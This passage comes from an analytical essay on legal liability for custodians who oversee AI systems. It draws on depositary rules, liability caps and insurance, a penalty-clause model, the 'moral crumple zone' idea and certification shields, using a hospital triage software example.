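Under Article 24 of the UCITS Directive, the liability of an investment fund's depositary depends on the task involved. If the depositary loses shares or bonds in its custody, it must return identical ones or their value without undue delay. It avoids liability only if it proves that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss and that no reasonable effort could have prevented it. For other losses, such as those from poor supervision of the manager, it is liable only if it was negligent or intentionally failed in its duties.

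This is the best of the three models for a custodian of AI. Strict liability is reasonable when a custodian loses an archived version, a key or the codes that verify a log, because such losses are easy to establish and the custodian can mostly prevent them. If it misses a fault in a few hundred records, carelessness is the fairer test, because whether it should have noticed the fault is a matter of judgement.

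One change would be necessary because nobody can replace the only copy of the old triage software, whereas a depositary can replace lost shares. Without that copy, the sepsis patient is back at a 47% chance and may lose the case. Courts could presume that the missing evidence would have supported the patient, as the new product rules do when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. If the presumption applied only against the custodian, a provider could not lose a case because of the custodian's mistake.

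A custodian could also unintentionally become subject to strict product liability. The Product Liability Directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A custodian who issues expiring keys arguably provides such a service. If a key failed and the triage software shut down, an injured patient might be able to sue the custodian as the maker of a defective component.

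### How much liability is enough?

Suppose a custodian earns €200,000 a year and faces a 1% chance each year of a €50 million judgment. Its expected loss is €500,000 a year, so it will refuse the post unless someone limits its liability or insures it. An insurer would charge at least that much, so the provider, the hospital or a public fund would have to pay most of the premium.

A company with few assets might accept anyway. If it owned only €500,000, it could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be €5,000. The patients would have a custodian that could not pay them. A rule on custodians' liability therefore needs compulsory insurance to go with it.

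The amount of liability also affects how carefully the custodian works. Suppose ordinary work costs €80,000 a year, and careful work costs €60,000 more but reduces the yearly chance of a judgment against the custodian from 3% to 1%. Some risk remains because courts sometimes blame careful people too.

| Most the custodian can have to pay | Expected judgments avoided by taking care | Yearly profit if careful | Likely result |
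|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €20,000 | €50,000 | Accepts the post and skips the extra work, which costs more than it saves |
| €5 million | €100,000 | €10,000 | Accepts the post and does the extra work |
| €50 million | €1 million | A loss of €440,000 | Refuses the post |

With these figures, any cap between €3 million and €6 million would work. Below that range the custodian would approve without proper checks, and above it nobody competent would apply. A real legislator would not know the probabilities and could easily miss the range, especially if one cap had to cover both hospital software and the most capable general models. The provider should remain liable above the cap, so that the limit protects the custodian without reducing what the patient can claim. Depositaries are not allowed to limit their liability by contract, but they can tolerate this because they know the value of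 the shares they hold.

High liability can also produce needless pauses. A patient whom the software ranks too low can point to an error and to a custodian who failed to stop it, but a patient who waits too long because the custodian paused the software may never learn why. If courts compensate only the first kind of injury, custodians will order pauses that hurt more people than they help. A court should judge a pause by the same standard as a decision not to pause, based on what the custodian knew at the time.

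Losses from the most capable models may exceed what private insurers can cover. Abdou supports a proposed government programme in which developers above a set level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, adjusted to its assessed risk. This would at least make risky training more expensive, if officials could estimate the risk.

### A model of the penalty ceiling

An oversight firm's promise to pay a large sum after a failure can also be evidence that it has staff who could take over when the AI fails. A hospital cannot easily check this directly, but a firm without such staff will lose money on the promise. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how large a promised payment courts will enforce. The model covers penalty clauses between businesses, not injured patients' claims.

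Let v be the value of the service and q the chance that the client can prove a failure that has occurred. The firm must promise to pay at least v/q to compensate the client fully on average. If the service is worth €200,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise €400,000. The promise is useful only if the firm or its insurer could pay that much and a court would enforce it.

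The chance of proof falls when the overseer and the AI system rely on the same underlying model, because they make some of the same mistakes:

q = θ(1 − s)

Here θ is the chance of proof with a fully independent check, and s measures shared errors. If θ is 0.85, the payment must be about 1.2 times the value with no shared errors and about 2.4 times the value when s is 0.5.

American courts generally limit such clauses to compensation for the loss. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have allowed more if the sum is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping human backup available could be such an interest, and then makes three assumptions:

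- Businesses draft every clause at the highest multiple of the loss that courts might allow, and a court either enforces it in full or cuts it to compensation.
- A court recognises the interest only if the clause would be large enough to show that the backup exists, given what businesses expect courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure.

The multiple of the loss that courts will enforce then depends on what businesses expect it to be. If they currently expect a multiple m, the next expected multiple is 1 + λF(m), where F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough, and λ is how far above compensation courts may go. With figures chosen to represent England, λ is 3. If businesses expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that is enough in about 46% of cases, so the expected multiple rises to about 2.4 and keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they start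 by expecting less than 1.77, it falls to 1, and no such promise can show that the human backup is real.

A long enough loss of insurance can cause the same fall, because a promise that nobody can pay gives courts no interest to protect. Bauer is referring to the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. In one run of the model, losing cover for a single period does no lasting harm, but after three periods without it the expected multiple falls to 1 and does not recover when insurance returns.

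Bauer had a computer check the central logic, but the figures are calibrated from legal sources and an earlier paper, not estimated from contracts. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. The damage would be limited, since businesses could redraft the payment to avoid the rule on penalties. The result about shared errors is more useful because it does not depend on how courts behave. A custodian who uses the same underlying model to check an AI system has to promise more to be as believable as one who does not.

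### When the overseer absorbs the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by leaving the nearest human with the blame.

Htin applies the idea to the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television programme. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received probation. The driver behaved badly, but Uber had given one person a monitoring job in which attention predictably fades.

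People can also face blame whatever they decide. In Htin's example, social workers who override a child-welfare algorithm may face blame for ignoring the data if a child is hurt, and those who follow it may face blame if it discriminates. A triage nurse who received the custodian's warning in May would be in much the same position.

The new product rules give EU patients some protection from this, since a provider cannot reduce their compensation by blaming the nurse. The rules protect the nurse less, because an employer can still discipline staff and prosecutors can still bring charges. A custodian could become a crumple zone for an entire hospital, because managers who hired one could say after every accident that safety was the custodian's job.

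Liability should therefore depend on what the overseer could see and do. If the hospital refused to supply interpreter figures and the custodian objected in writing, the custodian should not pay for missing a fault that only those figures would have revealed. It should pay if it had the figures and ignored them. If the custodian published a dated list of concerns to guard against capture, that list would also help a court decide which of these had happened.

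### Shielding certified developers from lawsuits

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they accept oversight. California's Senate Bill 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against suits over personal injury and property damage. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to accept stricter checks than the state could impose. California has since passed a law on independent verification organisations, but a state can certify such bodies without protecting the companies they check from liability.

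A liability shield takes effect when a system that a certifier approved has injured someone, so certification has already failed. The injured patient then loses the claim against the party best able to pay. The shield also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to developers. A developer facing a 2% yearly chance of a €50 million judgment would gain €1 million a year from complete protection, and could pay far more for an easy certificate than factories in Gujarat paid for false pollution reports.

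Htin prefers weaker protection, in which following a recognised standard counts as initial evidence of reasonable care. The injured person could still show that the company had been careless in some other way. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who comply with a recognised framework, such as the risk-management guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. But only the state attorney general can enforce that law, so it protects developers from state penalties but would not block a patient's lawsuit.

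EU product liability law offers no comparable protection. A manufacturer can avoid liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but a certificate alone is not a defence. The provider of the triage software would have to compensate the sepsis patient even if a notified body and the custodian had both approved the update.
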